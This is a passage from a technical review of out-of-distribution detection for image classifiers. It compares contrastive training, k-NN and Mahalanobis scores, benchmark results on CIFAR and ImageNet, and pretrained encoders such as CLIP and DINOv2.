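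The effect was strongest at the projection head's output, which spreads out most because the loss acts on it directly. Outlier detection there was only slightly better than guessing after ordinary contrastive training with large batches. Detection from the encoder's output was better, and it improved further when Sohn and colleagues made the projection head deeper.

The table shows what rotated negatives added on five datasets, treating one class at a time as known. Sohn and colleagues scored the embeddings with a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around the known data. The figures are average AUROC in percent:

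| Known data | Contrastive | With rotated negatives |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 groups) | 82.4 | 86.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| Cats and dogs | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| CelebA (faces; eyeglasses are novel) | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| Average, weighted by number of classes | 86.9 | 89.9 |

Like the k-NN score, a kernel density estimate assumes no particular shape, and it gave almost the same averages, 86.8% and 89.8%. The gain on faces is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance. Using mirror images as well as rotations raised the CIFAR-10 result to 93.7%.

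Sohn and colleagues measured these gains by training networks with and without rotated negatives. The claim that a less even spread causes the gains rests only on the correlation between spread and AUROC.

### When labels should help

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li) develops a theory for data with several known classes. It represents the training data as a graph whose nodes are all the possible views of the images. Without labels, the weight of the edge between two views is the probability of producing both from the same image. Labels add a second term, the probability of producing the two views from any two images of the same class.

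For example, suppose a dataset has two photographs of dogs and two of cats, each with two equally likely views. Without labels, the edge between two views of one photograph has weight ¼ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, and views of different photographs have no edge. If both terms have a weight of 1, labels add (½ × ½)² = 1/16 to the edge between every pair of views from the same class. This connects the two dog photographs to each other but not to the cats.

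Du and colleagues rescale the table of edge weights and look for embeddings whose dot products reproduce it as closely as possible. They show that minimizing a contrastive loss gives the same embeddings up to scaling. That loss uses squared dot products instead of SupCon's softmax, so their results apply to SupCon only by analogy. This approach lets them calculate the embeddings exactly for both known and novel images.

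They then compare how well a linear classifier could separate known from novel embeddings with and without labels, and prove a lower bound on the difference. The bound depends on the connections among the known images and on those between known and novel images. It implies that labels help most in any of three situations:

- The novel images are close to the known ones, as in near-OOD detection.
- The known images have few connections to one another without labels.
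- The known images have strong enough connections to labeled images of other classes.

In one illustration, the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. A network trained without labels mixes a third breed, Scottish Fold, with these two, and adding labels separates it. The network already separates dogs from cats without labels, so labels help less there.

The experiments agree with the first condition. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Du and colleagues found that labels improved AUROC by 12.3% on near-OOD data and 6.06% on far-OOD data. They varied the labels directly, and the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

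The two experiments use labels differently, which may explain why this seems to conflict with SSD's comparison, where the unlabeled network did better on the near pair of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues use labels in a contrastive loss and score by neighbor distance, while the supervised network in the SSD comparison is trained with cross-entropy and scored with a Gaussian fit. SSD+'s small gain over SSD on the same pair is consistent with the theory, although it is far below 12.3%.

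The theory's measure is also easier to satisfy than a real test, because a linear classifier that separates known from novel embeddings needs examples of both, while a k-NN detector has only the known ones. Labels could make novel images easier for a linear classifier to separate without moving them farther from their nearest known neighbors.

### Measuring collapse and detection together

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured neural collapse and novelty detection on the same networks. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch in three ways, and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers. The known data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups and TinyImageNet. For each network, they ranked 22 scores by how well they detected novelty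 and computed eight measures of collapse, such as how much the embeddings vary within a class and how closely the classifier's weights align with the class means.

Networks with similar collapse tended to favor the same scores. The correlation between how much networks differed in collapse and how much they differed in how they ranked the scores was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three ways of training VGG-13 and 0.70 for the transformers. The correlations were still between 0.32 and 0.59 after controlling for performance on known data, so how well each network had learned its task does not fully explain them.

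Scores based on class prototypes or on the distance to a class boundary did best in strongly collapsed networks. On the fine-tuned transformers, which had collapsed much less, the best scores more often measured how poorly a small set of directions reconstructs an embedding. This fits the geometry, since a single point summarizes a class well only when the class has shrunk almost to a point.

The best score also depended on how far the novel data was from the known data. On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit were strongest when the novel data was close. Scores that use the geometry of the embeddings did better when the novel data was farther away. These included NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbors with classifier confidence.

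The measures of collapse helped to choose a score in advance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model on the VGG-13 results that used only a network's collapse measures to shortlist scores, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score used everywhere. The method did not carry over to ImageNet models or fine-tuned transformers, where a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

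Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that these findings are correlations. The findings show which score suits a given degree of collapse, but not whether more collapse makes novelty easier to detect. Also, none of their networks were trained with SupCon, and the 22 scores did not include the plain k-NN distance.

An intervention needs to change the degree of collapse during training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe one such study, by Harun and colleagues, which found that stronger collapse improves OOD detection but makes the network generalize less well to OOD data. The example of dogs and cats would suggest the same trade-off. Tighter clusters leave more empty space in which an unfamiliar animal can be noticed, but later tasks can't use the coat colors that the network discarded.

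## How far do the gains hold on ImageNet-scale tests?

Most of the results come from CIFAR, which has images 32 pixels wide and ten or a hundred classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them closely related, so a detector that works with ten well-separated clusters may fail when a thousand are crowded together. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of scores and training losses on ImageNet. Later benchmarks added novel images that are harder to detect.

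### Two scores and two losses on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and four sets of novel photographs: iNaturalist (living species), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. They kept only categories that do not occur in ImageNet. The figures are FPR95 in percent, averaged over the four sets:

| Training | Mahalanobis | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.43 | 54.68 |
| SupCon | 63.24 (SSD+) | 38.47 (KNN+) |

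Switching from Mahalanobis to k-NN lowered FPR95 by 32.8 points on the cross-entropy network and by 24.8 on the SupCon network. Switching from cross-entropy to SupCon lowered it by 24.2 points with Mahalanobis and 16.2 with k-NN. The score therefore mattered more than the training loss here, whereas the training loss mattered more on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak performance of SSD+ to the larger number of classes, which makes it less realistic to model each class as a Gaussian.

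The cross-entropy Mahalanobis detector is a very weak baseline, with a false-positive rate not far from the 95% that random scores would give. On SUN and Places its AUROC was about 42%, so it usually ranked a novel scene as more typical than an ImageNet photograph. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier blame raw embeddings for such failures at ImageNet scale, and Müller and Hein's normalized version beat k-NN on ImageNet. The top row of the table therefore exaggerates the case against Gaussians. It is weaker evidence about SSD+, which already uses normalized embeddings.

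Sun and colleagues also report that KNN+ beat the best competing detector, ODIN, by 18.01 points. ODIN uses a softmax score with a temperature and a small change to the input image. It ran on the cross-entropy network, so the 18.01 points combine the effects of a new score and a new network.

### How much of the k-NN gain comes from Textures

The averages hide large differences between the four datasets (FPR95, in percent):

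| Novel data | Softmax | Energy | k-NN, cross-entropy | SSD+ | KNN+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 54.99 | 55.72 | 59.77 | 57.16 | 30.18 |
| SUN | 70.83 | 59.26 | 68.88 | 78.23 | 48.99 |
| Places | 73.99 | 64.92 | 78.15 | 81.19 | 59.15 |
| Textures | 68.00 | 53.72 | 10.90 | 36.37 | 15.55 |

On the cross-entropy network, k-NN is far ahead only on Textures. Over the other three sets, its FPR95 averages 68.9%, worse than softmax (66.6%) and energy (60.0%). Its AUROC over all four sets is 84.37%, also lower than energy's 86.17%. Adding the k-NN score to an ordinary ImageNet classifier should therefore improve detection of surface patterns, but detection of unfamiliar scenes and species should be roughly the same or worse.

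With SupCon training, however, KNN+ has the lowest FPR95 of the five detectors on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, averaging 46.1% across the three, though it gives up about 5 points on Textures. Contrastive training helps most on the data where k-NN had been weak, which is the best evidence in these results for combining it with k-NN scoring. KNN+ still accepts 59% of the Places images as in-distribution.

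Sun and colleagues got a similar result without a contrastive loss by applying k-NN scoring to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet with cross-entropy. FPR95 was 7.30% on iNaturalist, 48.40% on SUN, 56.46% on Places and 39.91% on Textures. The average was 38.0%, about the same as KNN+ on the ResNet-50. Mahalanobis scoring averaged 63.2% on the same transformer.

### Longer training and a better classifier

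The SupCon network differs from the cross-entropy network in more than its loss. Sun and colleagues trained it for 700 passes through ImageNet, with batches of 1,024 images and a temperature of 0.1. It classified 79.10% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 75.08% for the cross-entropy network. They report this improvement as 2.45 points in their text, but the difference in their table is 4.02 points. If better classifiers are also better at detecting novelty, some of the gain credited to SupCon may come from its higher accuracy.

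Vaze and colleagues found in 2022 that networks with higher accuracy on their known classes were also better at open-set recognition. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger argue in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) that earlier studies of this kind changed the architecture or the dataset along with the accuracy, so they could not isolate the effect of accuracy. Their own study keeps both fixed, using 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different augmentations, adversarial training, longer schedules or contrastive pretraining, including SupCon. They tested each network with 21 detectors on eight novel datasets.

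Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below it were adversarially trained, which lowers accuracy. Among the more accurate networks, strong regularization such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, compressed the features and made known and novel images overlap more. The SupCon network, at 79.10% accuracy, is in the range where higher accuracy did not raise AUROC on average.

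Krumpl and colleagues also split the known test images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, and computed the AUROC of each group against the novel images. The softmax score reached 90.72% on the correctly classified images and 67.70% on the misclassified ones, while k-NN reached 89.13% and 83.96%. A misclassified image usually gets a low softmax confidence and so looks novel, but it still lies close to some training images.

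These figures allow a rough estimate of how much higher accuracy raises AUROC. The AUROC over all known images is the average of the AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified images, weighted by their shares. Raising accuracy from 75.08% to 79.10% moves 4% of the known images from the misclassified group to the correctly classified one. This would add 0.04 × (89.13 − 83.96), or about 0.2 points, to the AUROC of k-NN, and about 0.9 points to that of softmax. The measured gain from KNN to KNN+ was 6.5 points, from 84.37% to 90.91%, so the reduction in errors on known images explains very little of it. A more accurate network may have better features in other ways, though, and Sun and colleagues did not separate the effect of the loss from that of 700 passes of training.

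### Near-OOD data in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues added two novel datasets that closely resemble ImageNet, which none of the earlier four was chosen to do. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's thousand classes. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs. For ImageNet, they tested a standard pretrained ResNet-50 with 76.18% accuracy. They also built ImageNet-200, a 200-class version for which they used a ResNet-18.

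The table gives AUROC in percent, with near-OOD before far-OOD. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before the network computes its logits. CIDER trains the network with a loss related to SupCon.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
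| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| k-NN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| CIDER | 90.71 / 94.71 | 80.58 / 90.66 | 68.97 / 92.18 |

On CIFAR-10, k-NN had the best near-OOD result of the 20 scores that Zhang and colleagues applied to an ordinary classifier, but on ImageNet it came 15th of 19. Its near-OOD result was 2.6 points better than softmax's with CIFAR-10, 1.8 points worse with ImageNet-200 and 4.9 points worse with the full ImageNet. On far-OOD data, its lead over softmax grew across the same three datasets, from 2.2 to 3.0 to 4.9 points. ASH was one of the worst detectors on CIFAR-10 but the best of these on ImageNet.

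Textures may again account for the far-OOD lead. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, k-NN beat softmax on Textures by 17.8 points of AUROC and lost to it on iNaturalist by 1.9. A gap as large as the one on Textures, on one of three datasets, would raise the average by 5.9 points, more than the 4.9-point lead in the benchmark. The two networks are not identical, so this is only an estimate.

The near-OOD weakness fits Park and colleagues' argument that neighbor distance ignores the classifier's boundaries. The choice of k may also contribute, because OpenOOD tunes each detector's settings on a small set of images held out from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD dataset. A k that suits those images may not suit SSB-hard. The relative Mahalanobis score, which has no k to tune, still beat plain Mahalanobis at this scale, by 21.6 points on near-OOD data.

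The k-NN row uses features from cross-entropy training, so it does not test KNN+. The closest substitute is CIDER, which pushes the classes apart on the sphere and packs each one tightly. Zhang and colleagues list it with k-NN among the detectors that need stored training embeddings. On ImageNet, CIDER was 2.1 points worse than k-NN on near-OOD data and 2.0 points better on far-OOD data. It is an imperfect substitute because it may have had much less training than the SupCon network. Zhang and colleagues used the official networks of such training methods where possible and otherwise fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-50 for 30 passes.

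A similar split appears on smaller datasets when features are learned without labels. Yang and colleagues, whose theory of label blindness came up earlier, paired SimCLR features with the k-NN score. On CIFAR-10, with novel classes close to the known ones, this detector's AUROC was 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the softmax score of a supervised network. On CIFAR-100 it was 68.8%, compared with 78.3%. With faces, cars or food as the known data and CIFAR images as the novel data, the detector's AUROC was at least 98.1%.

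Zhang and colleagues found that special training helped most on small datasets and that scores added to an ordinary classifier did best on ImageNet. They suggest that the more complicated training methods may need larger models or longer training. Their best near-OOD result on ImageNet, 82.16%, came from ASH on a network trained without a contrastive loss but with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image with the original.

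Sun and colleagues found that neighbor search takes only a few extra milliseconds per image, but Zhang and colleagues, who timed batches of 200 images, list k-NN among the methods that can increase scoring time by orders of magnitude. Hardware and search software probably explain part of the difference, so the few-millisecond figure depends on a fast search.

### A rerun of CSI

Zhang and colleagues also retrained CSI, which treats rotated images as negatives. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 89.51% on near-OOD data and 92.00% on far-OOD data. k-NN on an ordinary classifier scored about one percentage point higher on both. CSI had done better than k-NN in the KNN paper, where its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 24.16%, compared with 29.15% for k-NN on a cross-entropy network.

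The rerun probably understates CSI's performance. CSI reached only 91.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the rerun, compared with 95.06% for the ordinary classifier. Tack and colleagues had reported 94.8% for labeled CSI, and Sun and colleagues 94.38%. On CIFAR-100, CSI reached 61.60% and the ordinary classifier 77.25%, and CSI's far-OOD AUROC fell to 66.31%. The rerun's training differed in some way from the original, and a network that classifies this poorly is not a fair test of the method, though the result does show that CSI is hard to reproduce.

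CSI can't be compared on ImageNet because both Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that training it there took too much compute. RotPred, a related method that needs less compute, did scale. It keeps CSI's rotation classifier but drops the contrastive loss. It gives an ordinary classifier a second output that predicts how far an image has been rotated, and uses both outputs for detection. With CIFAR-10, it reached 92.68% on near-OOD data, ahead of CSI and k-NN. On ImageNet, it reached 76.52% on near-OOD data, slightly better than softmax, and 90.00% on far-OOD data, similar to k-NN.

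### Known images in the novel test sets

A test set can also contain images that are not novel. Places photographs are labeled by scene, so removing scenes whose names match ImageNet classes does not remove all the photographs that contain ImageNet objects. For example, a photograph of a kitchen may show a refrigerator, which is one of ImageNet's thousand classes. A detector that accepts this photograph is arguably correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

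The effect on the scores is easy to work out if the known images in the novel set look like ordinary test images. Let c be their share. A detector with a true AUROC of A will then measure

(1 − c) A + c/2,

because it can only guess when it compares two known images. With c = 0.2, detectors whose true AUROCs are 95% and 90% would measure 86% and 82%. Even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 19%, since it accepts 95% of the known images hidden in the novel set. Contamination therefore lowers every score and shrinks the gaps between detectors. It can also change their order. A detector that is good at finding a small refrigerator in a cluttered kitchen loses more than one that responds only to the general look of a scene.

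Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 Places images that overlapped with CIFAR classes, and 1,203 from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet that serves as near-OOD data for CIFAR. For ImageNet they did not use SUN or Places. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein went further with NINCO, which they built in 2023 in response to such noise in earlier test sets, inspecting the images by hand to exclude any with ImageNet objects. The KNN paper predates NINCO, and two of its four novel sets, SUN and Places, are scenes, so its absolute FPR95 values on those two are less reliable than its comparison between detectors on the same images.

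Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and flag known classes as novel when the images look unusual. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of the ImageNet test in which the known data also include corrupted photographs, drawings and other renderings of the same classes, and photographs from a newly collected test set. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. Softmax fell from 76.02% to 60.79% because it often flagged known objects in new styles. A detector that fits a k-NN or Gaussian score only to clean photographs cannot learn to ignore these changes in style.

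### Re-evaluations from 2026

Krumpl and colleagues found that no detector was best for every network. The type of novel data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained 21%, far more than the network or the detector explained alone. ReAct and SCALE, which alter unusually large activations, did very well on the original ResNet-50 but often much worse on networks with newer training recipes. k-NN's performance changed less. For networks with heavily customized training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as k-NN and relative Mahalanobis.

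A method's ranking can depend heavily on its implementation. GRAM, which looks for unusual correlations between features in several layers, ranked 16th of 19 on near-OOD ImageNet data in tests by Zhang and colleagues. It ranked near the top in tests by Krumpl and colleagues, who used code that follows GRAM's official implementation. Their test sets also include digits, clothing and synthetic images, which may explain some of the difference.

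A second concern is that detectors may learn to recognize the benchmark's novel datasets without learning anything about novelty in general. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) examines this in detectors that use some novel images to fit their settings. The usual check fits the detector on half of a novel dataset and tests it on the other half, so a detector can pass by recognizing that dataset. Lee and Kang instead fit each detector on all but one of the novel datasets and test it on the one left out. They call the difference in AUROC between the two tests the *inflation*.

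For a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings of 11 ImageNet models, AUROC was 98.91% with the usual check and 91.65% on the dataset left out. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, below the 80.84% of a score that uses no novel images. This inflation mostly does not affect the detectors in this report. Lee and Kang found none when they tuned a single number on OpenOOD's validation set. They tuned a constant in a Mahalanobis score, but k in the k-NN score is also a single number, so tuning it should not inflate AUROC either.

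The score without novel images, VarRatio, combines the same two quantities as MahaVar. Let d_c be the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, computed on normalized embeddings. The score is

S = log (min over classes of d_c) − log (variance of d_c over classes),

and a high value suggests novelty. In the earlier MahaVar example, the known image (distances of 1, 20, 20 and 20) gets S = −4.2 and the novel one (15, 20, 20 and 20) gets 1.2. Because the score is a ratio, it needs no constant to balance its two parts. It beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks, and its average AUROC on ImageNet was 89.13%.

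Near-OOD detection remains difficult even for recent methods. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal from a subspace to existing scores and tests the combination on SSB-hard and NINCO. On one ImageNet classifier, the energy score alone had an average AUROC of 64.82% on near-OOD data and 52.64%, close to chance, on far-OOD data. GEN, a score computed from the softmax probabilities, had a near-OOD AUROC of 82.96%. The added signal raised this to 84.95%, but FPR95 was still 52.62%. On the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, the energy score had a far-OOD AUROC of 89.47%, so a detector's results on one network don't reliably predict its results on another.

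With an ordinary ImageNet classifier, k-NN is a stable score that detects textures well and near-OOD images poorly, and Gaussian scores with normalized embeddings now outperform it on many networks. The advantage of KNN+ is less clear, because its large gain on ImageNet was measured on one SupCon network and four novel datasets, and neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested it on SSB-hard or NINCO. Krumpl and colleagues included both a SupCon network and the k-NN score, but their main analysis averages over networks or over detectors and does not report the combination separately. A fair test would train two ResNet-50s for the same number of epochs, one with cross-entropy and one with SupCon, and score both on the near-OOD sets with k-NN and a normalized Mahalanobis distance.

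## Do large pretrained models make special contrastive training unnecessary?

Most of the detectors described so far train their encoder on the known data. A designer can instead take an encoder already trained on a very large general collection, keep its weights fixed and compute the k-NN score on its embeddings, using the known images only as the stored neighbors. DN2, by Bergman and colleagues, does this with a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Newer encoders are trained on far larger collections. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions, using a contrastive loss that pulls each image towards its own caption, while Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone. The embeddings can therefore still come from contrastive training, and the question is whether it is worth repeating on the known data.

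### Frozen features with one known class

*PANDA* compares DN2 with three detectors that learn only from the known images: Deep SVDD, a one-class support vector machine and a network trained to predict rotations and similar changes. Each test treats one class as known. The figures are average AUROC in percent:

| Known data | Training images per class | Best of the three | DN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
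| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6,000 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 10,000 | 86.0 | 96.0 |
| DIOR (aerial photographs) | 649 | 73.3 | 93.0 |
| MVTec (industrial defects) | 242 | 77.9 | 86.5 |
| White blood cells | 59 | 75.4 | 87.4 |
| Birds | 30 | 64.4 | 95.3 |
| Flowers | 10 | 78.1 | 94.1 |

DN2 did better on every dataset. Its lead was smallest on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where each class has thousands of training images, and largest on birds, where 30 photographs are too few to train a network from scratch. Cats and dogs are an exception, perhaps because ImageNet contains many breeds of both.

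CSI, which is missing from this comparison, had an AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-10, higher than DN2's 92.5%. But DN2 measures neighbor distance on unnormalized embeddings, and Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, found that measuring it by angle instead raised DN2's AUROC to 95.8% without further training. They also plotted embedding lengths with birds as the known class and found that length did not separate birds from other images.

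CSI also depends much more on the amount of known data. With only 200 training images from CIFAR-10, it reached 81.3%. PANDA, which adapts pretrained features to the known images, reached 95.4% with the same 200.

### Why ordinary contrastive training damages pretrained features

PANDA continues to train the encoder so that the known embeddings move closer to their average. As with Deep SVDD, this loss is smallest when the encoder gives every image the same output. One remedy is to stop early, after about 15 passes through CIFAR-10. The other is to add a penalty on changes to the weights,

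(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²,

where wᵢ⁰ is the pretrained value of weight i and Fᵢ measures how strongly the ImageNet loss depends on that weight. The weights that matter most for recognizing ImageNet classes can then hardly move. PANDA reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10, which is 3.7 points above the original DN2 but only 0.4 above DN2 with normalized embeddings. Most of the apparent benefit of this training is therefore available without it.

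Reiss and Hoshen found that adapting pretrained features with contrastive training quickly made them worse, even though contrastive training usually outperforms losses that pull images towards a center. While training on CIFAR-10's airplanes, they tracked the average cosine similarity between different airplanes and between two views of the same airplane. The airplanes spread out over the sphere, but the two views did not become more alike.

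Their explanation is that pretrained embeddings of one class already occupy a small region of the sphere, so NT-Xent, which rewards an even spread, mostly moves the known images apart. This makes anomalies harder to detect, as it does in one-class training from scratch, and also destroys useful properties of the pretrained features. Lower temperatures did not prevent the damage.

Their remedy is to measure angles from the center of the known data instead of from the center of the sphere. Let c be the average of the normalized training embeddings before any fine-tuning. Each embedding z becomes

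m = (z − c) / ‖z − c‖,

and the loss is NT-Xent computed on the m vectors. Suppose three known images lie on a circle at −10, 0 and 10 degrees. The cosine between the outer two is 0.94, so ordinary NT-Xent would push them hard apart. Their average c lies at 0 degrees, 0.99 from the center of the circle. Measured from c, the outer two point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the middle one is nearly perpendicular to both. The images are already well spread by this measure, so training can concentrate on making two views of the same image agree.

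On CIFAR-10, the mean-shifted loss reached 97.2%, 1.4 points above k-NN on the frozen, normalized features. Adding a term that pulls embeddings towards the direction of the center c raised it to 97.5%. With a pretrained vision transformer, it reached 98.6%, against 95.7% for DN2 on the same network. But Reiss and Hoshen report that the loss is no better than ordinary contrastive losses when training starts from random weights, since the center then carries no information about the images.

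Some of the lead over CSI also comes from network size, because Reiss and Hoshen used a ResNet-152 for their main results. With a ResNet-18, the size CSI uses, their method reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10, half a point above CSI. On cats and dogs, however, it reached 98.4%, compared with 86.3% for CSI.

Starting CSI from pretrained weights lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 89.5%. Reiss and Hoshen attribute the drop to the rotation classifier, because pretraining helps it on anomalous images too. For example, a network trained from scratch on deer may use the antlers to tell which way is up, and so fail on horses. A pretrained network can use the position of the sky, which works for both animals. *PANDA* measures this effect for a detector based on rotation prediction. With pretrained weights, rotation accuracy on anomalous images rose from 51.6% to 61.3%, while accuracy on normal images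 fell slightly, from 94.0% to 92.3%, so the gap used to detect anomalies shrank from 42 points to 31.

### CLIP and DINOv2 on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 with an ordinary ImageNet classifier on the ImageNet version of their benchmark. All three were vision transformers of the same size. CLIP classified the images without any ImageNet training, while DINOv2 used a linear classifier trained on its frozen features. CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier at detecting far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 was better at detecting both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and it also classified the known images more accurately.

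In this test, Zhang and colleagues scored the images by the maximum softmax probability and the largest logit, the two scores that work with a CLIP model used this way, and did not use neighbor distance. They suggest that CLIP may do better once researchers develop detectors for it.

CLIP can classify without training images because it has a text encoder as well as an image encoder. The designer writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each known class and compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of the phrases. The score Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) is the largest softmax probability over these cosines:

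MCM(x) = max over classes of exp(cos(x, t_c) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(x, t_j) / τ),

where t_c is the text embedding for class c. Take three known classes and τ = 1. An image with cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 scores 0.356, and one with 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20 scores 0.338, so the second looks more novel. The method resembles a nearest-neighbor search in which one phrase per class replaces the stored training images, except that the softmax also makes the classes compete.

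*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) lists MCM's results on the four novel datasets that Sun and colleagues used for ImageNet. With a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, MCM's average FPR95 was 42.27%, compared with 38.47% for KNN+ after 700 passes through ImageNet with SupCon. CLIP came within four percentage points without any training on the known data, but its network and pretraining differ too much from KNN+'s for the comparison to isolate the effect of contrastive training. Two other CLIP methods, NegLabel and CSP, which also compare each image with labels for things outside the known classes, lowered FPR95 to 25.40% and 17.51%, respectively.

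On near-OOD detection, however, MCM did worse than a plain ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. MCM had an average AUROC of 68.12% on SSB-hard and NINCO. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the ResNet-50 reached 76.02% with the softmax score and 71.10% with k-NN.

### Using more than the last layer

Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested whether earlier layers of a pretrained encoder contain evidence of novelty that is missing from the last layer. They examined seven kinds of encoder, including CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised vision transformers. For each layer, they passed the intermediate embedding through the model's own final projection or classifier and computed the usual confidence score.

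A single earlier layer rarely did better than the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers helped CLIP considerably, other models less reliably, and supervised transformers hardly at all. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's gain to layers that differ in their internal features but often predict the same class, so averaging adds information without much contradiction. But in the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, averaging lowered FPR95 only from 37.16% to 37.09%.

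They choose the layers without using novel images, by trying combinations that always include the last layer. For each combination, they make a histogram of the scores of unlabeled known images and compute its entropy. The entropy is 0 if all the scores fall into one bin, and log 4, about 1.39, if they spread evenly over four bins. They pick the combination with the lowest entropy because they assume that known images with similar scores are easier to separate from novel ones.

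The theory has an obvious flaw, since a score that gave every image the same value would have zero entropy but detect nothing. In the paper's comparison of selection rules, picking layers at random did about as well on average as the entropy rule, but its results varied much more. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging layers, and the entropy rule makes a poor choice less likely.

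For ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as the known data, the change in FPR95 (in percent) was uneven:

| Novel data | Last layer | Combined layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67 | 15.98 |
| SUN | 37.41 | 45.58 |
| Places | 43.67 | 35.71 |
| Textures | 57.34 | 25.51 |
| Average | 42.27 | 30.70 |

More than two-thirds of the net improvement came from Textures, and detection of SUN's scenes got worse. These figures contradict Meza De la Jara and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that scenes gain the most and textures less. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 68.12% to 75.71%, about the level of the softmax score on the ordinary ResNet-50. Combining layers also usually improved the several other scores they tried, which were based on logits or class probabilities, but Meza De la Jara and colleagues did not test neighbor distance.

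### Did the pretraining data contain the novel classes?

A detector built on a pretrained model may have an advantage over one trained from scratch, because its encoder may already have been trained on the kinds of images that the test counts as novel. In the test with cats and dogs, DN2 treats dogs as novel when cats are known, but its encoder learned to tell cats from dogs using ImageNet's labels. CLIP's training captions cover a far wider range of subjects than those labels.

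Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with methods that train on outliers. In the first version of their benchmark, some outlier classes used in training also appeared in the test, which turned novelty detection into ordinary supervised classification. The newer version keeps the two groups of classes separate. The same rule is hard to enforce for an encoder pretrained on a huge collection, because someone would have to search the whole collection for the test classes.

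Whether this is unfair depends on what the detector is for. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) defines known data by the designer's task, not by what the encoder learned from. By that definition, a detector that rejects dogs in a cat application is working correctly, even if its encoder learned about dogs in pretraining. But testing it on dogs can't show how it would respond to something that was missing from the pretraining data too, such as a newly invented product. The scores of pretrained and scratch-trained detectors measure different abilities, so the difference between them doesn't measure how good a training method is.

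Overlap with ImageNet cannot explain all of DN2's advantage. ImageNet has no labels for types of white blood cell or for defects in manufactured parts, yet DN2 led by 12.0 points on the cells and 8.6 on the defects. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, it led by only 1.3 points. Datasets like these are a fairer test of pretrained features than CIFAR-10, because ImageNet contains classes similar to nearly all of CIFAR-10's.

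### Fine-tuned transformers

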